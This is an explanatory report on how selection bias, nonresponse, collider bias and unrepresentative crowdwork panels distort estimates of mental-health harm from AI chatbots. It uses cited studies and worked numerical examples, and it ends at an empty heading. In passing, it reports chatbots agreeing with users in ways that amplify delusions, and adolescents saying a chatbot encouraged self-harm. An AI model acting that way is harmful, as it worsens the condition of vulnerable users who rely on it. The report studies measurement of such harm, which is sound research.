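# Who is missing from AI user studies and why it biases harm estimates

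## What chatbot harm studies estimate and whom they ask

An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI, that converses in ordinary language. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used one in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Some people use chatbots for company or for help with distress, and clinicians, journalists and relatives have linked some of that use to delusions, self-harm and suicide. Researchers are trying to find out how common such harm is and how much of it the chatbots cause.

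Much of this research depends on volunteers. If they differ from the users who don't take part, the results will be off in a consistent direction. Statisticians call this error bias. The textbook chapter *The total survey error framework* explains it by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. Bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 results and the true value, while variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. Recruiting more people reduces the variance but not the bias if the same sort of person keeps staying away.

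### Prevalence and effect

A harm estimate can be a prevalence or an effect. Prevalence is the share of a population that has been harmed. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients in mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, a prevalence of 0.013%.

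The effect of chatbot use is the difference between an outcome for people who use a chatbot and what that outcome would have been for the same people without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so researchers compare groups. Suppose they randomly assign half of their volunteers to use a chatbot daily for a month. If the chatbot group then averages 52 on a loneliness scale and the other group averages 50, the estimated effect is two points. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a similar randomized study, which ran for several weeks and combined usage logs with questionnaires.

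An average effect can hide harm to some users. If 50 of 1,000 users lose ten points of well-being because of a chatbot, 50 gain ten points and 900 do not change, the average effect is zero but the prevalence of harm is 5%. Prevalence can in turn overstate the harm chatbots cause, because a count of people who became delusional while using them includes some who would have become delusional anyway. To address this, Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 cases by the chatbot's apparent role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3.

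An average effect also depends on who is in the study. In the review's randomized study, some heavy or emotionally expressive users showed more reliance and loneliness, while others had short-term relief. A different mix of volunteers could have produced a different average from the same chatbot.

### How researchers look for harm

Most estimates of chatbot harm come from four study designs. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and rely on what they remember and are willing to report. In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions, so that the groups start out alike. In a chat-log study, researchers analyze conversations by hand or with software, using logs that a company holds or that users have donated. In a health-record study, researchers search clinicians' notes for patients whose chatbot use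 came up in treatment. This requires no volunteers, but it includes only patients who saw a clinician and whose clinician recorded the chatbot use.

A growing number of studies also draw on reports of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who came forward to describe harm to themselves or to someone close to them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of a small group of people willing and able to report psychological harm. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon screened 214 news articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. Such collections can show that a kind of harm occurs and how it unfolds. They cannot be used to estimate prevalence, because nobody knows how many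 users the cases came from. Chung and colleagues note that their own percentages describe press coverage, not risk per user.

A scoping review is a literature survey that maps what people have reported on a subject without pooling it into a single estimate. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) applied this method to chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

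### From the target population to the dataset

The target population is everyone the estimate is meant to describe, for example all adults who used a chatbot in the past year. For a survey to describe such a population, Groves and Couper write in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, researchers must define it well, work from a list that covers all of it, give everyone on the list a known chance of selection, and then reach and measure everyone they select. "Rarely does everything go exactly right," they add. These steps are easier to follow with an example user, such as a 24-year-old in a first episode of mania who talks to a chatbot for most of the night.

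Researchers draw participants from a list or pool called a sampling frame. Chatbot companies have lists of accounts, but outside researchers usually have to use a general pool. Some use opt-in panels, including crowdwork platforms such as Prolific, whose members signed themselves up to take studies, usually for pay. Others use probability panels, such as the one Pew uses, whose organizers drew people at random from a population list and then invited them to join. Undercoverage occurs when the frame leaves out people in the target population. If the 24-year-old never joined Prolific, a Prolific study can't include that person, however carefully it is run.

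Researchers choose whom to invite from the frame. In a probability sample, everyone in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so only luck separates the people chosen from those left out, and statisticians can calculate its likely effect. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, and nobody has a known chance of selection. On many opt-in panels, researchers post a study and members pick it from a menu. This is self-selection, and members' reasons for taking part may be related to the outcome under study. For example, someone in a manic episode might ignore the menu for weeks or take every study on it.

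Nonresponse occurs when invited people do not take part because the invitation never reaches them, they decline or they are unable to answer. Researchers also screen some people out, for instance by excluding anyone with a history of psychosis to avoid putting them at risk. Attrition is the loss of participants after the study begins, as when someone answers the first questionnaire but is in hospital when the second arrives. Finally, analysts discard records that are incomplete or fail a check for careless answering. Every published percentage is based only on the records that remain.

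In the simplest account of nonresponse, the population divides into people who always answer and people who never do. Groves and Couper also describe a more realistic one, in which each person's participation is the toss of a weighted coin and the weights differ from person to person. Extended over the whole chain, the weight is a person's response propensity, the probability of ending up in the data:

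response propensity = P(in the frame) × P(invited, if in the frame) × P(takes part, if invited) × P(stays in the data, if taking part)

Because the terms multiply, modest losses at each stage produce a large loss overall. If users in crisis are 80% as likely as other users to be in the sampling frame, 80% as likely to take part and 80% as likely to stay in the data, they are only about half as likely to be counted (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even if invitations are perfectly fair. If any term is zero, the product is zero. The ratios can also exceed one, since a person who has been hurt by a chatbot may be unusually keen to answer questions about chatbots.

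Whether participants answer accurately is a measurement problem, separate from who participates, and a study can do well on one and badly on the other. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, includes a group that general surveys may have trouble reaching, but it relies on participants' recall of the past twelve months.

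### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or circumstances make harm from a chatbot more likely or more severe. The groups that come up most often are people with psychosis or mania, people with suicidal thoughts, socially isolated people, minors, and people in a temporary crisis, such as a bereavement or several sleepless nights. These groups overlap. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 7 had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and 7 had schizophrenia.

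The reasons for the list vary in strength. *Technological folie à deux* offers a mechanism: chatbots tend to agree with their users, and people whose illness already makes it harder to test beliefs against reality, and who have few others to talk to, have little to counter that agreement. It concludes that such people "may" face greater risk. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites an expert commentary that names much the same groups, which shows agreement among clinicians more than it adds data. For minors, the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, with higher rates among the younger ones.

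To confirm that a group is at higher risk, researchers need to include members who used chatbots and came to no harm, but collections of harm reports leave these people out. Bergson and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, between their 28 patients and 17 others with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use. The two groups did not differ significantly in past hospital stays or suicide attempts, though with so few patients only a very large difference would have been significant. However, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 others.

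That result matters for sampling because a person in a first episode has usually not been diagnosed with psychosis before. If a researcher had asked those 17 patients a month earlier whether they had ever been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, most would presumably have answered truthfully that they had not. A broader question about any psychiatric treatment would have identified more of them, since 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient care, including at least 13 of the 17.

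A user's vulnerable period can also end before anyone measures it. Suppose one user in ten has a two-week crisis at some point in the year. On any given day, only about 0.4% of users are in crisis (0.10 × 2/52), so a one-day survey of 1,000 users would include about four of them on average, even if people in crisis answered surveys as readily as everyone else. The other 96 or so who had a crisis that year would look like ordinary users in the data unless the researchers asked about the past.

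### Current users, former users and people who never started

Whether someone is missing from a study depends on its target population, and researchers who study chatbot harm can choose from at least three such populations.

The narrowest population studied is current users. OpenAI's published rates of possible mental health emergencies, for example, cover only users active in a given week. People who stopped after a frightening experience and people who have died fall outside that definition, so they don't count as missing data. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 news reports for which Chung and colleagues had complete severity coding. Press coverage favours deaths, so little can be inferred from this proportion about users in general, but people who die are also absent from every later survey.

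If the target population includes former users, people who quit count as missing whenever the sampling frame or questionnaire overlooks them. Pew's surveys show how easily that happens. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes former users. Its 2026 categories are in the present tense, people who "ever use" chatbots and people who "do not ever use" them, so a former user may well be counted as a non-user. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the non-users about five possible reasons (lack of interest, privacy, accuracy, not knowing how, and fear of being judged), but not about bad experiences.

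The widest target population is everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot, and counting them changes the rate of harm. If 2% of users have been harmed and 49% of adults are users, about 1% of adults have been harmed through their own use. In the adolescent survey above, a little over 60% of respondents used chatbots and 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm. If the 47.1% is a share of all respondents, the share among users could be as high as 78%.

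*Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) argues for studying people who do not use chatbots, because developers learn what chatbots should do from the logs, ratings and user studies of people who already use them, and those people are far from a random sample of the population. In its survey of 230 people, rural participants were 40% less likely than urban ones to be regular users, and women were 30% less likely than men. Many of the 23 people interviewed, who rarely or never used chatbots, wanted to learn but had found nobody to teach them. Crowdwork platforms reach few people like this. Fewer than 5% of the 500 Americans whom Zhou and colleagues recruited on Prolific in September 2025 had never used a chat model, while 66% of all Americans had never used ChatGPT as of that June. The first figure covers every chat model and the second covers only ChatGPT, but that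 difference could hardly explain such a large gap.

Zhou and colleagues are concerned with whose needs shape the technology, and their argument applies only partly to harm. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, but 21%, or roughly one American adult in ten, said they were at least somewhat likely to. Non-users also tend to be older; 77% of people over 64 never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. A harm rate measured among current users may therefore poorly predict the rate among the next people to start using chatbots.

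In experiments where nearly every volunteer has used chatbots before, the comparison group consists of experienced users who have been asked to stop for a while. Such a trial can estimate the effect of using chatbots more or less, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of starting to use them.

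## How missing people change a harm estimate

Missing people bias a prevalence estimate when a user's chance of being in the data is related to whether a chatbot has harmed them. A hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 users illustrates the size of the error. Of these users, 50,000 (5%) are vulnerable, and the chatbot has harmed 4% of them, or 2,000 people. It has also harmed 0.2% of the other 950,000, or 1,900 people. The true prevalence of harm is therefore 3,900 in 1,000,000, or 0.39%.

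Researchers invite every user to a survey, and 2% of the vulnerable users answer, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose that harmed and unharmed people within each group are equally likely to answer, and that everyone answers truthfully. The researchers receive 1,000 answers from vulnerable users, 40 of which report harm, and 95,000 from other users, 190 of which report harm. That makes 230 cases in 96,000 answers, a prevalence of 0.24%.

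The survey is also misleading about who is harmed. Vulnerable users make up 51% of all people harmed but only 17% of the cases in the data (40 of 230), so a reader of the results would conclude that chatbots mostly harm ordinary users.

### The bias formula

The size of this error follows from each person's response propensity. Write p for a user's propensity and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for a harmed user and y = 0 for anyone else. A person with a propensity of 0.10 contributes, on average, a tenth of an answer to the dataset. In a large survey, the average outcome among respondents is therefore close to the average of p × y over all users, divided by the average of p. Subtracting the true average of y leaves the bias:

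bias = mean(p × y) / mean(p) − mean(y) = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of p and y, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. So the formula becomes:

bias = covariance of response propensity and outcome / mean response propensity

On the invented platform, the mean of p is 0.096, because 96,000 of the 1,000,000 users answer. The mean of p × y is 0.00023, and mean(p) × mean(y) is 0.096 × 0.0039 = 0.0003744. The covariance is the difference, −0.0001444. Dividing it by 0.096 gives −0.0015, or −0.15 percentage points, which matches the gap between 0.39% and 0.24%.

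If a population consists of two groups, and people in each group are equally likely to answer whether or not they were harmed, the covariance is the product of the two groups' shares of the population, the difference in their propensities to answer and the difference in their rates of harm. Here that is 0.05 × 0.95 × (−0.08) × 0.038. The product, and therefore the bias, would be zero if vulnerable users answered as often as others, or if chatbots harmed both groups at the same rate.

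For prevalence, the formula has an equivalent that is easier to use:

prevalence in the survey = true prevalence × (response rate of harmed people / response rate of everyone)

In the example, 230 of the 3,900 harmed users answered, a response rate of 5.9%. The overall rate was 9.6%, so the survey's estimate is 61% of the true prevalence (5.9 / 9.6). Researchers know the overall response rate but almost never the rate among harmed users. If they knew which users were vulnerable, they could correct the estimate in this example by weighting, because the sample is distorted only in its mix of vulnerable and other users.

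### Why the response rate is a poor guide

The response rate, or mean propensity, is only the denominator of the fraction, so a low rate does not by itself bias the estimate. If 2% of vulnerable users and 2% of other users had answered, the estimate would have been correct on average, even though the response rate would have been far below 9.6%.

Raising the response rate can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the researchers send reminders, which double the response rate among ordinary users to 20% but leave it at 2% among vulnerable users. The overall response rate rises to 19.1%, and the estimate falls from 0.24% to 0.22%, further below the true rate.

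In 2008, Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialized studies of nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the size of the bias. A National Academies report on survey nonresponse draws on their work and concludes that putting more money, training and effort into raising response would not reliably solve the problem.

Response rates still matter, because when nearly everyone answers, the few who are missing can't change the result much. On the invented platform, the 904,000 users who didn't answer could change the estimate a lot, and calculating bounds shows how much. A low response rate makes a large bias possible, but it isn't evidence of one.

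The bias also differs between questions in the same survey, because y changes from question to question while p stays the same. If 70% of vulnerable users and 70% of other users open the chatbot on a phone, the invented survey will measure phone use almost perfectly. Its close match with the company's figures on phone use would not show whether its harm estimate is accurate.

### More answers around the wrong number

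Researchers usually publish an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions if chance were the only source of error. The interval narrows as more people answer. The table shows the results of running the invented survey at different sizes with the same propensities. The last row is for a platform with ten times as many users.

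| Users invited | Answers | Cases of harm | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 960 | 2 | 0.21% | 0.03% to 0.75% |
| 100,000 | 9,600 | 23 | 0.24% | 0.15% to 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 96,000 | 230 | 0.24% | 0.21% to 0.27% |
| 10,000,000 | 960,000 | 2,300 | 0.24% | 0.23% to 0.25% |

The true value is 0.39% in every row. Only the smallest survey's interval contains it, and that interval is clearly too wide to be precise. The larger surveys look far more trustworthy, but their intervals exclude the true value.

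The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng splits the error of any sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the whole population between the outcome and being in the data (1 for people in it, 0 for everyone else). The fraction of the population in the data is f, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The equation is exact however people came to be in the data, as long as the recorded answers are true. On the invented platform it gives −0.0079 × 3.07 × 0.0623 = −0.0015, the same error as before.

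A correlation of −0.0079 is not negligible for a rare outcome. If none of the 3,900 harmed users had answered the invented survey, the correlation would still have been only −0.020, and −0.0079 is nearly two-fifths of that.

Meng also converts the correlation into an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate if everyone answered. It is roughly f / (1 − f), divided by ρ². For the invented survey this comes to about 1,700 people, so bias reduces the effective sample size by more than 98% from the 96,000 who answered. Meng's own example is a large political survey from the 2016 American presidential election, in which Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part and say they supported him, with a correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would give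 an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Population size also matters, contrary to what most people learn about sampling. In a true random sample, ρ shrinks towards zero as the population grows. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink, and if it doesn't, the error grows with the square root of the population when measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size. The error in the invented survey is about 8 standard errors. On a platform with 100 million users and the same propensities, it would be about 79. The error would still be 0.15 percentage points, but with the larger sample the researchers would be far more confident in the wrong figure.

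Researchers can't calculate ρ from the survey alone, because the variable that records whether someone took part is 1 for everyone in the data. They need an outside figure for the true value of what the survey measures.

### The vaccine surveys

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with counts of COVID-19 vaccine doses given in the United States, compiled by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited Facebook users through their news feeds and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 per round from households for which the bureau had an email address or mobile number. The Axios–Ipsos poll collected only about 1,000 per round, but it used a probability panel recruited by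 post, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

By May 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse survey overestimated it by 14. The Axios–Ipsos survey was off by about 4 points, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10.

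Bradley and colleagues could explain only part of the error. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey had far too few of them. But Household Pulse corrected for education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. In one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll, 21 of the 995 respondents had been offline until Ipsos gave them internet access. Removing them raised the vaccination estimate by half a point. This suggests that a few hard-to-reach people can affect an estimate, though these 21 were too few to account for the gap between the surveys.

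A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the data defect correlation does not account for errors other than sampling bias, and that it cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first objection is fair. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also includes measurement errors, such as people misreporting their vaccination, so it is better read as a general index of data quality than as a measure of selection alone. Their data on trends are mixed. Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, but the Facebook survey's ranking of the states came to agree fairly well with the CDC's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

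*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 answers overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 overstated it by 14. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a poll for the 2024 American election. As state samples grew, the estimates of Trump's vote tended to miss the result by more than their margins of error. In states such as California and Texas, they missed by more than 10 standard deviations.

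Small surveys can be biased too. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure. The bias can go in either direction. Of the 34 German surveys in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, 24 significantly overestimated vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 and 5 significantly underestimated it. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 points.

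Researchers who study chatbot harm are in a worse position than any of these, because nobody keeps an official count of people harmed by chatbots. A survey as wrong as the Facebook one could go uncorrected for years.

### When harmed people are keener to answer

So far, the vulnerable users have been reluctant to answer. If people hurt by a chatbot are instead eager to describe what happened, the same formula produces an overestimate. Suppose 30% of harmed users on the invented platform answer, compared with 10% of everyone else. The researchers would count 1,170 cases in 100,780 answers, a prevalence of 1.16%, which is about three times the true rate.

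Research on gambling shows that non-response can inflate an estimate of how many people are at risk. Heirene, Cobb-Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Non-response bias in gambling surveys*, invited 24,829 customers of two Australian betting sites to a survey and had account records for all of them, including those who ignored the invitation. Only 7.88% responded. The odds that the site's system had flagged a customer as at risk were 1.91 times as high among responders as among non-responders. If flags were rare, the flagged share among responders would have been nearly 80% above the share among all invited customers.

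Part of that difference came from people who had stopped betting and had little reason to answer. When Heirene and colleagues looked only at customers who had gambled in the past 30 days, the ratio fell to 1.34. In a second sample, from a venue with gaming machines, responders and non-responders barely differed, although only 183 people responded. This suggests that a chatbot survey sent to every account ever opened may over-represent heavy users because they are still using the chatbot and will see the invitation.

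The wording of the invitation can also change who answers. Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025), in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, invited 6,745 members of a British probability panel to a survey. A random half received an email that described the topic as "Betting, lotteries and games", and the rest received one that called it "Health, wellbeing and recreation". The response rate was 41% in both groups, but respondents who received the gambling invitation were 4 percentage points more likely to report having gambled in the past year. The questionnaires were identical, so the most likely explanation is that the gambling invitation attracted more gamblers and fewer non-gamblers. The experiment also shows that two surveys with the same response rate can have different biases.

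The result for harm is less certain. The share of people with at least one sign of problem gambling was 1.8 percentage points higher in the group that received the gambling invitation, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study of this size had only a 30% chance of detecting an effect that small. Sturgis and colleagues could not tell which invitation gave the more accurate figure because they did not know the gambling habits of the people who did not respond. They expect a larger effect in surveys of the general public, because recipients of those surveys read the invitation more closely than experienced panel members do.

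A study titled "Chatbots and your mental health" could easily attract people with a story of harm to tell, while people in crisis ignore it. The first bias would raise the harm estimate and the second would lower it, so they might partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Even if they did, the sample would have too many recovered users and too few acutely ill ones.

### Average effects in experiments

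A randomized experiment can make a fair comparison without a representative sample. As long as the volunteers stay in the study, the difference between the randomly assigned groups at the end is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on those volunteers.

The average effect on all users may differ from the average effect on study participants. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* makes this point about unrepresentative samples in general. The difference can be large when vulnerable users react differently from others and few of them volunteer.

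Suppose daily chatbot use raises distress by 0.4 standard deviations in vulnerable users, a moderate effect, and has no effect on anyone else. Vulnerable users are 5% of the population, so the average effect is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 standard deviations. They make up about 1% of respondents to the invented survey (1,000 of 96,000). In an experiment whose volunteers had the same proportions, the average effect would be 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, a fifth of the population average.

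Missing people can also change the sign of the estimate. Suppose distress falls by 0.01 standard deviations among the other users. The chatbot then raises average distress by about 0.01 standard deviations in the population (0.02 − 0.0095) but lowers it by about 0.006 among the volunteers (0.004 − 0.0099). A flawless experiment would correctly show a small benefit to the volunteers, but a company or regulator that applied this result to all users would wrongly conclude that the chatbot reduces their average distress.

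Neither average would be detectable in practice. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group. For an effect of 0.004, they need about 980,000. So even a perfectly representative experiment with 1,000 participants would almost certainly miss this harm too, because only about 50 of them would be vulnerable. An experiment restricted to vulnerable users could detect their effect of 0.4 with about 100 people in each group. When estimating effects, researchers therefore gain more from recruiting enough vulnerable users and analysing them separately than from matching the population. This depends on knowing beforehand who is vulnerable and being able to include them safely.

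### False and hidden links between use and distress

Many studies are observational. Researchers ask volunteers how much they use chatbots and how distressed they are, then look for an association. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that a skewed sample can bias such associations as well as prevalence figures, although health researchers often assume the associations are unaffected.

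Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 users are heavy users, and 10% of both heavy and lighter users are distressed, so use and distress are unrelated. In a survey, 25% of the distressed heavy users respond, because the topic seems to be about them, but only 10% of everyone else does. The heavy users in the data would then be 250 distressed people and 900 others, so 22% of them would be distressed, compared with 10% of the lighter users. The researchers would report that heavy users are more than twice as likely to be distressed, when the difference came only from who responded.

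Uneven participation can also hide a real link between heavy use and distress. Suppose 20% of 10,000 heavy users are distressed, compared with 10% of lighter users. If only 4% of the distressed heavy users respond, while 10% of everyone else does, the heavy users in the data will be 80 distressed people and 800 others. Their measured distress rate will be about 9%, slightly lower than the 10% measured among lighter users.

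Epidemiologists call this collider bias because two influences "collide" in a third variable, which here is whether someone is in the data. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students who are good at academic work, at sport or at both. Among its students, the two abilities are negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among applicants, because applicants who are bad at both are missing. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to studies of hospital patients, people tested for the virus and volunteers.

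Missing people do not always distort the association between heavy use and distress. Suppose heavy use doubles a person's chance of answering, whether or not they are distressed, and distress halves it, however much they use the chatbot. In the example with no real link, the data would then show distress in 5.3% of both heavy and lighter users. That is about half the true prevalence, but the researchers would correctly find no association. More generally, the odds ratio, a standard measure of association, is unchanged when the two effects multiply in this way. It becomes biased when heavy use and distress together change participation by more or less than their separate effects multiplied. This could plausibly happen in chatbot studies, because someone who spends the night talking to a chatbot while becoming delusional may be much harder to recruit than either a cheerful heavy user or a distressed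 person who rarely uses one.

Random assignment prevents this bias at the start of an experiment, because people join before they know which group they will be in. The bias can return if people later leave for reasons connected with both the chatbot and their health. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and 100 in each become distressed, so the chatbot has no effect. If half of the distressed people in the chatbot group drop out and everybody else stays, 5.3% of those left in that group (50 of 950) will be distressed, compared with 10% of the control group, and the chatbot will appear to protect people.

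## Who answers on crowdwork platforms and opt-in panels

Many studies of chatbot users recruit through Prolific, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or CloudResearch's Connect panel. *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* describes MTurk as a place where businesses and researchers hire anonymous workers to complete brief tasks for small payments. Prolific and Connect work in much the same way. A chatbot user's answers count only if that person joins the platform, passes its vetting, matches the researcher's filters, chooses the study and passes the quality checks.

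### From sign-up to submitted answers

To join, a person has to hear about the platform, want to do short tasks for small payments, and open an account. The USC Schaeffer Center suggests that the pay may attract people with low incomes or no job. All three platforms admit only adults, so minors have a response propensity of zero.

The pools are also fairly small. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts Prolific's active membership at 101,954 people in the United States and 53,504 in the United Kingdom, or roughly one in 2,600 American adults and one in 1,000 British adults. People aged 55 or over are underrepresented, making up only 17% of the 2,500 members surveyed for the paper, compared with nearly two-fifths of adults in the countries those members came from.

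Platforms vet new accounts, and researchers add their own entry rules. On MTurk, researchers commonly admit only workers who have completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 95% of them approved. Someone too unwell to concentrate may abandon tasks or fail attention checks, which are questions with one obvious answer meant to catch careless readers. Rejected work lowers a worker's approval rate, so a bad month could keep them out of studies for much longer.

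Members also fill in a profile that covers things like age, work, health and technology use. Researchers use these answers to prescreen members, sometimes excluding people with a psychiatric history, and members who don't match never see the study. Profiles go out of date, so a person who started using chatbots or received a first diagnosis after completing the profile will be in the wrong group.

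Eligible members see a study's title, payment and estimated duration, and places go to whoever takes them first, so the launch time affects who takes part. When Sehgal and colleagues opened their survey during the British morning, 71% of respondents were in the UK, although British members make up 32% of the pool across the three countries they recruited from. The survey also drew too few people with under 100 approved submissions. A user who talks to a chatbot until dawn and sleeps past noon could miss a study that fills quickly.

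For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) paid 3,270 British members of Prolific £0.15 each for a one-minute screening survey and found 1,166 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 1,043 completed the main survey, which paid £0.75 for about five minutes. Grosse and Ebert then excluded 137 who had failed a quality check, answered too fast or contradicted their screening answers, leaving 906 people, or 78% of the 1,166 who qualified.

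Fewer people take part when a study asks more of them. Before their survey, Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific members to donate their ChatGPT histories. Of 2,884 eligible members, 767 did so, and 408 of those later also supplied usable records of their Prolific work. That left 14% of the eligible members in the final group.

Grosse and Ebert call their screening sample representative because it matched the British population on age, gender and ethnicity, and they give it a margin of error of 2%. That margin assumes random selection. Matching on three characteristics doesn't ensure that the sample has the right share of people who are depressed, isolated or awake all night.

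### Depression among crowdworkers

Evidence suggests that crowdworkers are more likely than average to be depressed, even though they have to be well enough to follow instructions and finish tasks. In 2018, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues gave two large groups of MTurk workers the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks (*The Turker Blues*, 2019). Respondents screen positive for major depression if they report at least five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, on more than half the days, but a positive screen is not a clinician's diagnosis.

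Ophir and colleagues also ran six to eight checks on each person's answers for signs of carelessness, such as impossible reading speeds and long strings of identical answers. They flagged IP addresses that seemed to belong to fake accounts or people outside the United States. The depression rate depended heavily on which participants passed the checks.

| MTurk workers | May–July 2018 | October 2018 |
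|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished | 18.5% | 27.5% |
| Passed every check | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| Failed one check | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| Failed two or more | 31.5% | 55.1% |
| Suspicious internet address | 38.6% | 61.9% |

Careless answers inflate the measured rate of depression because most healthy people should score near zero, and random clicking pushes their scores towards the middle of the scale. Someone who answered all nine questions at random would meet the criteria for major depression about 44% of the time.

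Most of what data cleaning removes looks like noise, though it probably also removes some depressed people, whom a harm study needs and who may fail checks because they find it hard to concentrate. Careless workers reported taking psychiatric medication about as often as attentive ones (24.6% of those who failed two or more checks, against 18.5% of those who passed them all, a difference that was not statistically significant). If the careless workers' depression scores were genuine, one would expect a much larger difference.

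Even among the attentive workers, 11.0% met the criteria for depression in October 2018, about three times the 3.6% of American adults who did in a national health survey that used the same questionnaire. Carelessness therefore accounts for around 70% of the gap between the raw MTurk figure and the national one (16.5 of 23.9 percentage points). The attentive workers were also about twice as likely as people in the national survey to report taking antidepressants or mood stabilizers (15.5% against 7.1%).

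Ophir and colleagues could explain less than half of the remaining gap by the workers' characteristics. MTurk workers were younger than people in the national survey, which raised their expected rate of depression, but better educated, which lowered it. Gender, age, income, education and work together accounted for only about 4% of the gap. Exercise, sleep and time spent sitting accounted for over a third, but poor sleep and inactivity can be symptoms of depression, so they do little to explain why depression is more common among crowdworkers.

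Ophir and colleagues suggest that the unexplained part of the gap may arise because crowdwork attracts people who are already vulnerable, because the work is isolating, or because people admit more on a screen than to an interviewer in their home, which is how the national survey collected its answers. If people do admit more on a screen, some of the gap comes from the survey method, and crowdworkers are less unusual than they seem. The idea that crowdwork attracts vulnerable people may fit earlier studies that found clinical levels of social anxiety in about half of MTurk workers, compared with 7% to 8% of the population, though those samples may also have included careless answers.

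The approval rule does not seem to have kept many depressed workers out. The first MTurk study required 100 completed tasks and a 95% success rate, while the second accepted workers with a wide range of experience and reputation. Depression rates among attentive workers did not differ significantly between the two studies.

There is less evidence on loneliness. Ophir and colleagues measured it only to check their depression scale and made no national comparison. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 on Connect in October 2025, and 15% had no friend they could confide in. In the same sample, 34% had moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, and 18% had thought about killing themselves in the past year. The invitation may have raised these figures, because it described a survey about seeking help for mental health.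 It seems to have reached many people with experience of therapy, since 70% had seen a mental health professional at some point.

A crowdwork study may well have too many people with depression, but it could still have too few with mania or psychosis, who may have much more trouble keeping an account in good standing.

### How false answers swamp a rare harm

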